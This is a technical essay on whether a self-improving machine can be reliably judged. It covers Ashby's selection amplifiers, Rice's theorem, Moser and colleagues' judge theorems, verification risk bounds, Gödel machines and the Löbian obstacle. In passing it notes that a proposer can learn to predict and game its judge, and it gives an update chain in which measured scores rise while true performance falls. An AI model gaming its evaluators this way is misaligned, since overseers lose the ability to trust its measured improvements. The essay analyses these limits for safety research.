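Ashby accepted the point about where the selection comes from. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he wrote that the total selection, measured in bits, can never exceed the sum of the separate selections. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits, so after a two-bit selection and a three-bit one, at least 0.7 bits must still come from somewhere, even if only a coin toss. He called apparent amplification "supplementation", in which another source adds to the designer's small contribution. A crane's designer knows that all its power comes from coal or oil, but for the man using it to load ships, the crane does amplify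 his own power.

A thermostat shows how large the supplement can be. Suppose a water bath needs its temperature corrected up or down 100 times a day for a year, which takes 36,500 one-bit selections. If building the thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the builder gets about 36 times as much selection out as he put in, because the water supplies the rest by being too hot or too cold. So the critic is right that the selection has to come from somewhere, but wrong to assume that the designer must supply all of it.

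### Selection by veto

Ashby proposed building such a machine by connecting the system that needs changing to a second system that can come to rest only when a chosen condition holds. The second system keeps disturbing the first, vetoing one state after another, until the first reaches a state that satisfies the condition. The designer specifies the condition and builds the veto, but doesn't need to know which state will pass.

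Ashby had built a machine like this, the homeostat. It has four boxes of electrical components, each with a needle, and the boxes all act on one another. The condition is that all four needles stay stable at the centre. A bystander can set the connections however he likes. If the needles don't settle, the machine switches to other settings until they do. Ashby took about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers, without working out in advance which would restore stability.

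Ashby also proved that if a machine of this kind settles into a final state, that state satisfies the condition, because in any other state the random source would still be changing the machine. In the terms introduced earlier, the veto is sound with respect to its own test. The proof does not establish that the machine will ever settle. Ashby relied instead on a general tendency of systems to run to equilibrium. Cosma Shalizi, in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* (2025), admires Ashby's work but points out that he overstated this tendency elsewhere, since some chaotic systems keep moving through nearly all their possible states.

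The homeostat only keeps four needles centred, and a patient person could have found a good setting by trial. But the part that tests the settings only has to register where the needles are, while what it selects is a working arrangement of four interacting boxes. A selector can therefore be much simpler than what it selects, which is hard to explain under the absolute version of the objection.

### The mechanical chess player

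Ashby had already asked in 1952 whether a machine could surpass its designer at something the designer cares about. He raised the question in a paper called *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* and at one of the Macy conferences, a series of meetings in New York on cybernetics. He set aside machines that win by calculating further ahead than their designers, and asked whether one could win by better strategy. In his proposal, random variation supplies moves that the designer could not have thought of, and wins and losses decide which rules of play survive. The designer has to know the rules of chess and recognise checkmate, but doesn't have to understand why the surviving rules of play work.

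Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked on John von Neumann's computer at Princeton, objected that randomness adds no information. He was right about the random source by itself. Ashby later described a random factor as one uncorrelated with the system under study. Yesterday's price of a gold share can serve as the random factor in an experiment on a rat in a maze because it has nothing to do with the rat, and for the same reason it contains no information about the maze. The chess machine gets its information from the results of games.

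A later theorem separates the two contributions. Touchette and Lloyd (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, studied how far a controller can reduce the uncertainty, or entropy, in a system's state. A controller that acts without looking gains nothing by choosing its actions at random, because some single fixed action always does at least as well. A controller that looks first can do better, within a limit:

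ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

ΔH_open is the largest reduction in entropy that a controller can achieve without looking at the system, ΔH_closed is the reduction it achieves when it looks first, and I(X; C) is the number of bits of information it gets about the system by looking. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller doesn't look, the switch is still equally likely to be on or off afterwards. If it looks, it gets one bit of information and can make sure the switch always ends up off, which removes one bit of uncertainty.

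This supports Bigelow for a machine without feedback, but randomness can still be useful to Ashby's machine. The best fixed action helps only someone who knows which action it is, and trying actions at random while recording the results is one way to find out.

Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer at MIT, raised a different objection, that limits on a machine's analysis also limit its strategy. If the machine can look only three moves ahead, it is hard to see how it could find a plan that takes twenty. But the results of whole games contain information about consequences that nobody calculated. A rule such as keeping the king sheltered may help the machine thirty moves later, far beyond what it can foresee, and the benefit can still show up in its record of wins. Wiesner's objection holds for a machine that has to justify each rule by analysis before adopting it, but Ashby's machine chooses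 rules by their results in play.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero later did much of what Ashby had in mind. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how it started from random play, knowing only the rules of chess, and within 24 hours of training played better than any person. It also beat Stockfish, a champion chess program. AlphaZero looks ahead too, so it doesn't meet Ashby's conditions exactly. But it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish, so it didn't win by sheer calculation.

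Its programmers had to supply less judgement about chess than their predecessors. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that all earlier strong programs for chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, had relied on rules of thumb specific to the game. It also notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. The same learning method worked for all three games, but each game needed separate training based on its own wins and losses.

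### Selection needs information

Ashby stated in *What is an intelligent machine?*, a 1961 conference paper, that no machine can select better than chance unless it has "received and processed" information. The only limit he saw on how intelligent a machine could become was the amount of information it could handle. The same limit applies to people, however brilliant.

This explains how a machine can end up better than its designer. The editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, sums up the chess argument by attributing the machine's design to both its explicit designer and the environment that sends it information. Ashby's favourite example was the mammalian brain. Genes hold too little information to specify everything an adult brain does, but they build a brain that can learn, and experience supplies much of the rest.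 A regulator can therefore build another with greater capacity than its own. Ashby credited natural selection, which needs no designer, with building the first regulator in such a chain.

What counts as receiving information is less obvious. AlphaZero received nothing from outside after its programmers gave it the rules and started it. Strictly, those rules already determine the best move in every position, so the games it played against itself added no information about chess that the rules didn't imply. The games still gave the program results it had not yet computed, and Ashby's word "processed" has to cover this. A system can keep improving in isolation at tasks where computation alone settles the result, such as chess or formal proof, but it cannot find out in isolation whether a new drug works, however long it computes.

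A limit on the amount of information does not put a similar limit on its value. A six-digit combination contains about 20 bits, and anyone who learns it can open the safe, however much the contents are worth. A judge that receives only a few bits about each candidate may still make very valuable choices if those bits are the right ones.

### How long selection takes

Ashby expected the objection that his method would take far too long, and spent the second half of the paper on it. If a solution has a thousand components, each of which can take a hundred values, testing every combination takes up to 100¹⁰⁰⁰ trials, so many that testing a million combinations every microsecond would make practically no difference. But if the machine can find the right value for each component separately, it needs at most 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one per second.

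Selection is fastest when each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities, so that finding one item among N takes about log₂ N questions. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby imagined searching for one particular atom in the visible universe, which he estimated to contain about 10⁷³ atoms. Halving the number of remaining atoms once a second would find it in just over four minutes.

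These figures depend heavily on how much the judge can report. Suppose that only one of the homeostat's 300,000 settings worked. If the judge could identify which half of the list contained it, the search would take at most 19 answers. If the judge could only accept or reject one setting at a time, the search would take about 150,000 trials on average, and the first trial would yield less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Searching component by component also requires a judge that can recognise a correct component while the others are still wrong.

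Ashby gave reasons to expect the easier cases to be common. Many systems consist of parts that hardly affect each other, small changes often have small effects, and past experience rules out much of the search. A model can also replace the real thing, as when Le Verrier and Adams located Neptune with pencil and paper instead of sweeping the sky with a telescope. He admitted that chess is a harder case, because moving a piece one square can change the whole game. It is an empirical question whether designing minds is more like designing aircraft or playing chess in this respect, and Ashby claimed only that the possibility was open. His argument does not refute the weakest version of the recognition objection, which is only that judging becomes slow.

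### What the designer still has to supply

Klaus Krippendorff's dictionary entry on Ashby's idea, *Intelligence Amplification*, lists what such an amplifier needs. One system generates alternatives, and another selects among them by a criterion specified from outside. Information circulates between the two until the criterion is met. The designer doesn't need to know all the alternatives, but if he specifies all the good moves himself, the machine can be no better than he is.

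So the judge doesn't need more insight as the candidates improve, as long as results keep arriving and the designer could say at the start what counts as a good result. That last requirement is hard to meet outside games. Ashby hoped to apply his method to society, and suggested searching for an organisation that would be stable with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten crimes of violence a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. A government could meet all three conditions by locking up anyone it thought likely to be violent, and the machine would accept this result because Ashby's list doesn't mention liberty. The method also rejects one state of society after another until it finds an acceptable one. People would have to live through the rejected states unless the search used a model, whose accuracy someone would have to judge.

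A fixed condition would also cap recursive self-improvement, just as the homeostat stops changing its settings once its needles are centred. Chess avoids this because the condition can be to beat the current champion, which gets harder with each new champion. The designer writes the condition once and never has to understand how later champions play. A builder of AI systems could use the same condition for any task in which two versions can compete and something reliable decides the winner. "Be more intelligent than the previous version" has the same form, but it doesn't specify what the versions should compete at, and Ashby's method leaves that choice to the designer.

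## Theorems on whether any test can certify improvement

Ashby's method needs a test that a machine can carry out on every candidate. If the condition is "more intelligent than the previous version", the builder needs a program that correctly judges any candidate against it. Computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can compute, rules out such a program. How much this matters for self-improvement depends on how wide a range of candidates the test must handle.

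### Rice's theorem and superintelligence

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no procedure can do this for every program and every input. Running the program isn't enough, because a program that is still going after a year may finish the next day.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of the function that adds one to a number. Infinitely many programs compute it, some in very roundabout ways, and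 no algorithm can separate all of them from the programs that compute something else.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied these results to intelligent machines. Their main proof shows that no checker can always tell whether a program will harm people. Suppose one could. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if T halts on I, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. They add that, by Rice's theorem, "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived".

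The same construction works for intelligence if a superintelligent program replaces the harmful act. The combined program is superintelligent if T halts, and otherwise it never does anything. A detector that was right about every program would again solve the halting problem.

This supports the recognition objection less than it seems to, because the hard cases are very odd machines. One of them might search for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture before answering its first question. A laboratory would notice that it doesn't answer and choose something else. Rice's theorem also rules out a general test of whether a program adds one to its input, yet engineers can check that a calculator adds. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge made a similar point about harm in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which followed press coverage of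 the journal version. It said that the argument does not rule out practical work on safety.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They think these methods would not work on a superintelligence, because it could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could predict its behaviour in every situation, but a judge needs much less than that to choose between two candidates.

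### Intelligence and running time

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Rice's theorem may not apply to intelligence. The theorem covers what a program computes, not how it computes it. For example, some Turing machines (the standard idealised computers) have exactly ten internal states and others do not, but anyone can check this by counting. Fox calls a trait semantic if programs that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it. All other traits are syntactic, and Rice's theorem does not apply to them.

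Fox suspects that intelligence is syntactic because it depends partly on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would probably have thought it less intelligent, however good the answers. A programmer can slow any program down with idle loops without changing its answers. So if intelligence requires answering within some time limit, two programs with identical answers can differ in intelligence. Fox is more confident of this conjecture for superintelligence, which has to beat people at every intellectual activity, including bullet chess. If the conjecture is right, Alfonseca and colleagues have not shown that superintelligence is undecidable.

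Fox is right about the theorem, but a small change to the halting construction covers many traits that include a time limit. Suppose that being intelligent means answering every question well, within a time limit that grows with the length of the question. We can then write a program that, given a question n symbols long, first runs T on I for n steps. It then answers the question well if T has not halted, and answers with nonsense if T has. If some fast and intelligent program exists to supply the good answers, and the time limit leaves room for the extra steps, the new program is intelligent exactly when T never halts. A perfect detector of fast intelligence would therefore solve the halting problem too.

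The difficulty comes from asking about every question, however long. A finite exam with a time limit avoids this because the examiner can run the program and mark the answers.

### A candidate that runs its own judge

Self-improvement requires comparing two programs, and Moser and colleagues prove their theorems about this comparison. Every agent is a program, and so is the judge, which always halts with a verdict on whether the candidate q should replace the current agent p. The true score J may be uncomputable. As before, a sound judge accepts q only if J(q) > J(p), and a complete judge accepts q whenever that holds.

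Their Theorem 1 is that no judge can be both, even for a very simple true score. Let J(p) be 1 if the agent prints 1 when given the input 0, and let it be 0 in all other cases, including the case where the agent runs forever. The current agent p prints 0, so its true score is 0. The candidate q works as follows:

1. It runs the judge on the pair (p, q).
2. If the judge accepts q, it prints 0.
3. If the judge rejects q, it prints 1.

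The judge always halts and either accepts or rejects q, so q halts too. If the judge accepts q, then q prints 0 and is no better than p, so the judge is not sound. If the judge rejects q, then q prints 1 and is better than p, so the judge is not complete.

Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that programs like the candidate exist, even though the candidate seems to need a copy of itself inside itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, explain how this works with a quine, a program that prints its own source code. A quine stores a template of itself as data, and its instructions fill the gap in the template with the template itself, which produces the program's complete text. The candidate q can rebuild its own text in the same way and pass it to the judge.

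The proof extends beyond printing a digit to any true score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as a worse program and a better one both exist. For example, if the current agent plays chess badly, a candidate could run the judge on itself, then play just as badly if the judge accepts it and like a grandmaster if the judge rejects it. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this nearly restates Rice's theorem, because once p is fixed, "better than p" is a property of q alone. Their proof also shows how to use any judge's code to build a candidate on which that judge fails.

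However intelligent the judge is, it fails because q acts after the verdict and does the opposite. Even a judge that could prove theorems no person could follow would fail, although p and q only print a digit. On the recognition objection, by contrast, the judge fails for lack of ability, so a more able judge would help. Theorem 1 applies equally to judges far above and far below the candidate's level, so it puts no limit on r(x), the highest level at which a judge of level x is still reliable.

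A cautious judge also loses very little here. If it rejects q, it misses an improvement, but it can still accept an ordinary program that always prints 1, which is just as good. Self-improvement continues as long as the judge accepts enough improvements.

### Searching, tossing coins and asking a person

One might therefore require only that the system find one improvement in a list, if the list contains any, rather than judge every candidate correctly. Moser and colleagues call a program for this task a searcher. The searcher may even read the code of the program that generates the list. It is sound if whatever it returns is an improvement, and weakly complete if it returns something whenever the list contains an improvement.

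Theorem 2 is that every searcher fails on some list. For a given searcher, that list begins with a candidate q, and all the other entries are copies of the current agent p. q runs the searcher on this list, prints 0 if the searcher picks q, and prints 1 if it doesn't. If the searcher picks q, it has picked something no better than p. If it doesn't, q is the only improvement on the list, and the searcher must either return a copy of p or wrongly report that there is no improvement.

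This list is a hard case, because a searcher could succeed if the list also contained the ordinary program that prints 1. The theorem rules out a searcher that succeeds on all lists, but Moser and colleagues state that this does not rule out self-improvement or useful judges for restricted settings. The proof also needs candidates whose behaviour depends on the judge, so it fails if the proposer has no information about the judge. In practice it is hard to keep that information from the proposer, because a proposer that sees which of its patches pass can learn to predict the verdict and then to game the test.

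Letting the judge toss coins doesn't help either. Suppose a randomised judge gives the wrong verdict at most a third of the time on every pair. Since it always halts, only finitely many sequences of tosses can occur for a given pair, so an ordinary program can work through them all and calculate the probability that the judge accepts. A program that accepts exactly when this probability is at least one half would never be wrong, which contradicts Theorem 1. Hiding the judge's code makes it harder to construct a candidate that the judge gets wrong, but such a candidate still exists. Dividing the work between several AI agents that propose and review doesn't help either, because a single program can simulate them all.

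The theorems cover only programs that always halt with a verdict, so they don't apply to a judge that consults a person. Moser and colleagues treat this as a reason to base some decisions on information from outside the loop. People may still be imperfect judges. Fox argues on physical grounds that no machine can compute anything a Turing machine cannot, and the argument seems to apply to brains too. But a person can know things about the candidate's users that neither program contains, and a candidate can't easily run a copy of the person to learn the verdict in advance.

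Soundness alone is easy to get, since a judge that rejects everything is sound. A more useful sound judge accepts a candidate only if it comes with a proof that it is better, which a simple program checks. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps, works this way. Such a judge can never be complete. In the digit example, showing that q is better than p may require proving that p runs forever, and for infinitely many pairs no fixed proof system can prove this.

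### What a time limit restores

Both guarantees hold again if the judge uses only a measured score. Let J_T(p) be 1 if the agent prints 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. The searcher runs the current agent for at most T steps, then does the same with each candidate on a finite list, and returns the first candidate with a higher measured score. The time for generating each candidate is also limited, so the searcher can't wait forever for the next one. With a limit of 1,000 steps and a list of 50 candidates, the tests take at most 51,000 simulated steps. By Theorem 3, this searcher always halts, returns only a candidate with a higher measured score than the current agent's, and always finds such a candidate if the list contains one.

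The self-referring candidate no longer causes a problem. It has to run the searcher before it prints anything, and the searcher spends up to T steps testing that candidate alone. The candidate therefore can't finish within T steps, so its measured score is 0 and the searcher is right to reject it. If nothing else on the list is an improvement, the search ends without finding one, and the candidate would print 1 if allowed to keep running. The searcher would then have missed a real improvement, but this loss doesn't matter.

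The limits can grow from round to round, as long as the judge can calculate them before it starts. So the theorem does not imply the kind of ceiling that a fixed test imposes.

It does not guarantee that judging will be feasible, either. Moser and colleagues extend it to agents that act in a simulated environment, provided that the numbers of actions, observations and steps are finite and the probabilities are exact fractions. To compute the expected score exactly, the judge has to go through every possible sequence of events. With ten possible observations at each of twenty steps, there can be 10²⁰ sequences. In practice, judges test a sample and accept some risk of error.

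### Six tasks and three updates

The guarantees of Theorem 3 hold for the measured score, but the true score may move in the opposite direction. Moser and colleagues show this with a chain of updates that involves no self-reference and no attempt to deceive the judge.

Suppose there are six tasks, and the judge counts how many the agent gets right within T steps each. The true score is the number it gets right with no time limit. The first agent, p₀, gets all six right but idles for T + 1 steps on each before answering. Each successor answers one more task correctly at once, gets one more wrong, and remains slow but correct on the rest.

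| Agent | Fast and right | Slow and right | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The judge accepts all three updates, and each time it is right about the measured score. Over the run, the measured score rises from 0 to 3 while the true score falls from 6 to 3. With 2k tasks, the same construction makes the true score fall from 2k to k over k updates.

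A time budget large enough for the slow answers to arrive exposes the loss. The four agents then score 6, 5, 4 and 3, with p₀ the best. Moser and colleagues recommend a small budget for ordinary rounds and a larger one from time to time. This works well if the system has kept its old versions, because it can then go back to p₀. It doesn't completely solve the problem, because the same chain with longer delays would defeat the larger budget. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the decline could be if the proposer adapted to the schedule of checks.

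Whether p₃ is worse than p₀ also depends on what the agent is for. A user who needs every answer within T steps would get nothing from p₀ and three right answers from p₃, and on Fox's view of intelligence p₃ might be the more intelligent. The example proves that relying on a correct judge of the measured score can make a system worse. It doesn't show how often this happens, which depends on how often real updates give up something valuable that the test ignores.

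### Certifying a measured score from a sample

In *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a working judge for the finite case. In each round a program generates several edited copies of itself, and the judge compares them with the current version on a fixed set of tasks, each marked right or wrong. The judge selects a candidate that meets the required improvement, returns a verdict that none does, or runs out of budget and keeps the current version.

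It saves effort by stopping once the answer is clear. If the current version gets 60 tasks out of 100 right, a candidate that has failed 45 of its first 80 can reach 55 at most, so the last 20 tasks can't change the verdict. The judge can usually stop much earlier by taking the tasks in random order and accepting a stated risk of error. It also tests the current version only once on each task and reuses the result for every candidate. Wang and colleagues tried it on six recorded runs in which a language model rewrote its own instructions. On average it needed 19.4% of the results that a full comparison would have used, and it gave no wrong verdicts.

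A small risk in each round can still add up over many rounds. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a judge can approve safe changes forever while the total risk of approving unsafe ones stays finite. The question is about safety, but the arithmetic is the same for a judge that must almost never approve a change for the worse. If the measurements of safe and unsafe changes follow overlapping bell curves whose means are Δ standard deviations apart, the best possible judge that approves a fraction δ of the unsafe changes will approve this fraction of the safe ones:

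Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the judge faces a million changes and the risks may add up to no more than 1, so that δ is one in a million. If Δ = 1, the judge can approve only about 0.0087% of the safe changes, or 87 in a million if all of them are safe. If the permitted risk per change has to shrink fast enough, for example in proportion to 1/n² at step n, the expected number of approvals stays finite however long the process runs. A judge that approves only changes it has proved safe avoids the limit, because its risk is zero at every step.

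The calculation holds Δ fixed, but a judge can ease this limit by measuring each change more than once. If the errors are independent, averaging 36 measurements multiplies Δ by six, and with Δ = 6 the formula gives about 89% instead of 0.0087%. Lu has a related result for a judge whose individual checks each wrongly pass a bad candidate at most a third of the time. To keep the total risk below 5%, the judge can take the majority result of 179 fresh, independent checks per candidate for a thousand candidates, or 303 per candidate for a million. The work per candidate therefore grows much more slowly than the number of candidates.

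All of this depends on the checks being independent. A language model asked the same question 179 times may make the same mistake every time. Reusing a test also breaks the guarantee, even if its contents stay secret. In Lu's example, a hidden test consists of one task drawn at random from N. The first candidate can do only the first task, the second only the second, and so on. Each has a 1 in N chance of passing, but if the judge tries them all against the same hidden task, one is certain to pass.

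Lu also gives a rule that allows for a difference between the test and actual use. The judge compares the candidate with the current version on m fresh tasks, records each difference in score as a number between −1 and 1, and accepts only if the average difference exceeds

τ + b + √(2 ln(1/δ) / m).

Here τ is the gain the judge requires, δ is the accepted risk of error, and b is the most by which the test might overstate the real gain. Suppose every comparison is a win or a loss, and τ and b are both 0. With 16 comparisons and a 5% risk, the candidate has to win at least 13. More comparisons shrink the last term but not b, which someone has to justify from other evidence. If the test could show a full win when the candidate has become worse by the maximum amount, b is 2 and no candidate can pass. In the six-task example, a judge could run any number of fresh tasks under the same time limit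 and still approve the decline.

### Faster search and wider reach

Lu mainly asks what a successor's higher score is evidence of. The successor may be quicker at finding solutions that the old system could also have found, or it may be able to get solutions accepted that were previously out of reach. The program-repair experiment with two search procedures showed purely the first kind of improvement. Lu uses the same kind of program to show what the second kind requires.

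Suppose a program has four yes-or-no inputs. It combines the first two by AND, OR or XOR (which gives yes if exactly one input is yes), does the same with the last two, and then combines the two results. The repair agent may change the two lower operations but must leave the top one as AND. Its task is to write a program that answers yes if the first two inputs are both yes or the last two are both yes. On the inputs yes, yes, no, no, the right answer is yes. But all three operations turn no and no into no, and AND then makes the final answer no. So no permitted program solves the task, however cleverly the agent searches. If the agent may also change the top operation to OR, the task is easy. With eight inputs, the same change in permissions raises the number of solvable tasks from 81 to 2,187.

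Lu's general result is that a successor can solve a task beyond its predecessor's reach only if the checker accepts something it would previously have rejected, or if the successor may submit something its predecessor could not. Lu calls the result elementary, and it follows almost directly from the definitions. It still helps prevent loose readings of benchmark scores, because a rising score under fixed rules shows only that the system has become better at finding what those rules already allowed.

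For the recognition objection, this means that a fixed judge sets a ceiling, though possibly a very high one. A program that checks proofs by fixed rules will accept a proof of any theorem that follows from its axioms, including theorems nobody has thought of yet. A system judged by such a checker could improve for a very long time without any change in the rules. A test suite of a few hundred tasks sets a much lower ceiling.

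Moser and colleagues ask whether a judge can reach the right verdict once the true score is settled. Lu also considers cases where the true score isn't settled. Suppose a person privately picks 0 or 1, and the right output is whichever number they picked. A checker that cannot find out the number can avoid mistakes only by accepting nothing. More computing power would not help, because nothing the checker can read contains the number. The person needs to supply it only once, and any other reliable source would do just as well.

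## Theorems on agents that must understand or trust their successors

A judge that tests candidates by running them learns only what happens in those runs. It could instead study a candidate's design and work out, before running it, that the new system will do better. The impossibility theorem of Moser and colleagues applies however strong the judge is. But a judge's strength can matter when it reasons from a design, so theorems about this kind of judging are closer to the recognition objection.

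### The Gödel machine

The best-known design of this kind comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which earns rewards from its environment, and a proof searcher. The searcher has axioms describing the hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever its builders know about the environment, and the utility function, which is usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. It generates pairs, each consisting of a new program and a proof, until it proves a statement of this form:

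utility of switching to the new program now > utility of carrying on as before.

The machine then hands control to the new program, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher. The final check of the proof is simple however sophisticated the new program is, because the searcher can extend a proof only by a few fixed operations, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, and none of them can introduce an invalid step.

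Carrying on as before includes continuing to search, so the right-hand side already accounts for every better program the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is "globally optimal", provided the axioms are consistent. Here, that means switching to the new program has higher expected utility than waiting for this searcher to find another, though a better program may exist. Consistency isn't enough to guarantee this, because consistent axioms can still be false, and the machine may then use them to justify a bad rewrite.

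The design deals with the regress of versions, in which testing one successor requires testing all the later ones. The utility of a rewrite includes its effect on all later rewrites, so one proof covers them all. The machine also doesn't need to calculate either utility exactly. In Schmidhuber's example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the brief time the change takes.

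A Gödel machine must still miss many real improvements. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unproved. Some rewrites are improvements that the machine's axioms can't prove, and it has to ignore these, along with any rewrite whose proof it can't find in time. The initial searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the running time. If the programming language has 50 instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets about one part in 10³⁴ of the time. The search is optimal only in the sense that the resulting slowdown stays a constant factor as the problems get harder.

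Schmidhuber considers the objection that Rice's theorem leaves only trivial improvements provable. He answers that the theorem concerns infinite domains, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life. That seems right, but whether a new learning method will do better next year still depends on next year's data, and nobody can write axioms that settle what those data will be like. The machine can record an observation, such as a test result, as a theorem, but it then needs another axiom to connect past results with future ones. Schmidhuber thought that people could not do much either where no proof exists, but engineers constantly test and adopt changes that they can't prove to be improvements.

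### Approving a successor whose actions nobody can predict

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played moves its programmers could not foresee, but they had good reason to expect it to play well. Yudkowsky writes in *Vingean reflection* that they knew how the program searched through possible games, and could conclude that it was trying to win and was going about it effectively. He calls this kind of reasoning about another agent Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

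MIRI's *New report* (2015), which presents a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, applies the principle to self-improvement. An agent can't predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, because it would then already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor in abstract terms. Standard expected utility theory models this poorly because it values each option by its consequences, which here include the successor's choices. The principle holds only for prediction in a reasonable time, since Deep Blue's programmers could have worked out any of its moves by hand, given enough time.

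Under Vinge's principle, the judge can't follow the successor's thinking. This resembles the recognition objection, but it leads to a different question, which is whether the judge can approve the successor anyway. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study this question with a simple two-part agent. A suggester, which may be very clever but nobody fully trusts, proposes an action together with a proof that the action is at least as good as a safe default. A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it takes the default.

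Anyone who believes that the verifier's proof system proves only true statements can conclude that this agent never does worse than its default. The agent itself generally cannot use the same argument to approve a successor built in the same way.

### The Löbian obstacle

Let T be the proof system that both the parent and the successor use. To approve the successor, the parent has to reason as follows:

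1. The successor will depart from its default only if it finds a proof in T that the new action is at least as good.
2. If T proves that an action is at least as good, then it is at least as good.
3. So whatever the successor does will be at least as good as its default.

The parent can confirm the first step by reading the successor's code, but it has to prove the second in T for every action the successor might take. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, is a serious obstacle to this. It shows that a system T that includes arithmetic can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if T already proves φ.

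To prove this, suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged system then proves that T does not prove φ. It therefore proves its own consistency, because assuming that φ is false leads to a contradiction only if T proves φ. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

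In the agent's case, φ is "this action is at least as good as the default". If T proved the second step for every action, it would also prove that every action, including wrecking the laboratory, is at least as good as the default. So if T proves only true statements, it can't prove the second step for every action, and the parent can't approve the successor by this argument. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle, a name they take from Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff.

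An agent runs into the obstacle even when it considers leaving its own code unchanged, so it does not come from the successor's greater intelligence. Intelligence matters indirectly, because a parent that could list everything its successor would do could prove each action acceptable separately and would not need to trust the successor in general. By Vinge's principle, a parent can't make such a list for a smarter successor.

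Speeding up the proof searcher, Schmidhuber's example, now looks harder to justify than he suggests. Finding proofs faster is valuable only if acting on them is good for the machine, and the machine can't prove in general that what it will later prove is true. Fallenstein and Soares, who note that their agent closely resembles a Gödel machine, expect proofs that justify such a change to be very difficult to find.

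Simply adding the missing trust as an axiom makes matters worse. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed eventually and doesn't mind when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed later. An agent that trusts its later proofs concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so it waits. It reaches the same conclusion at every step and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't justify waiting in this way, so it presses the button.

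Yampolskiy lists Löb's theorem and the procrastination paradox as two separate obstacles to self-improvement. In this model they are alternatives, because an agent runs into Löb's theorem if it trusts its successors too little and the procrastination paradox if it trusts them too much.

### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed the simplest workaround, giving each successor a weaker proof system than its parent's. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent using T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, which can trust one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the successor uses T₀, and the same argument can't justify another rewrite.

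Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory, and they are right if the goal is a theory of endless self-improvement. The limit matters less in practice, because an agent could start at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ and approve a million rewrites. The successor also loses very little by having a weaker proof system. The parent's argument assumes nothing about the new suggester, so the successor can have a far cleverer one. A parent with a mediocre suggester can therefore approve a successor that will find actions the parent would never have thought of. This is hard to reconcile with the absolute version of the recognition objection, although the parent proves only that the successor will do no worse than a default the parent already accepts.

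Fallenstein's more ambitious solution is an infinite sequence of proof systems in which each trusts the next. Every system proves only true statements, and because the sequence never reaches a weakest system, an agent can justify any number of rewrites. But each system trusts the next only about statements of a restricted form, which claim that something checkable holds at every point in time. An example is "Up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world", asserted for every t. "The button will get pressed eventually" is excluded because no finite wait can refute it. Fallenstein and Soares show how to put a claim about expected reward into the permitted form, if later rewards count for progressively less and a program can compute all the quantities involved.

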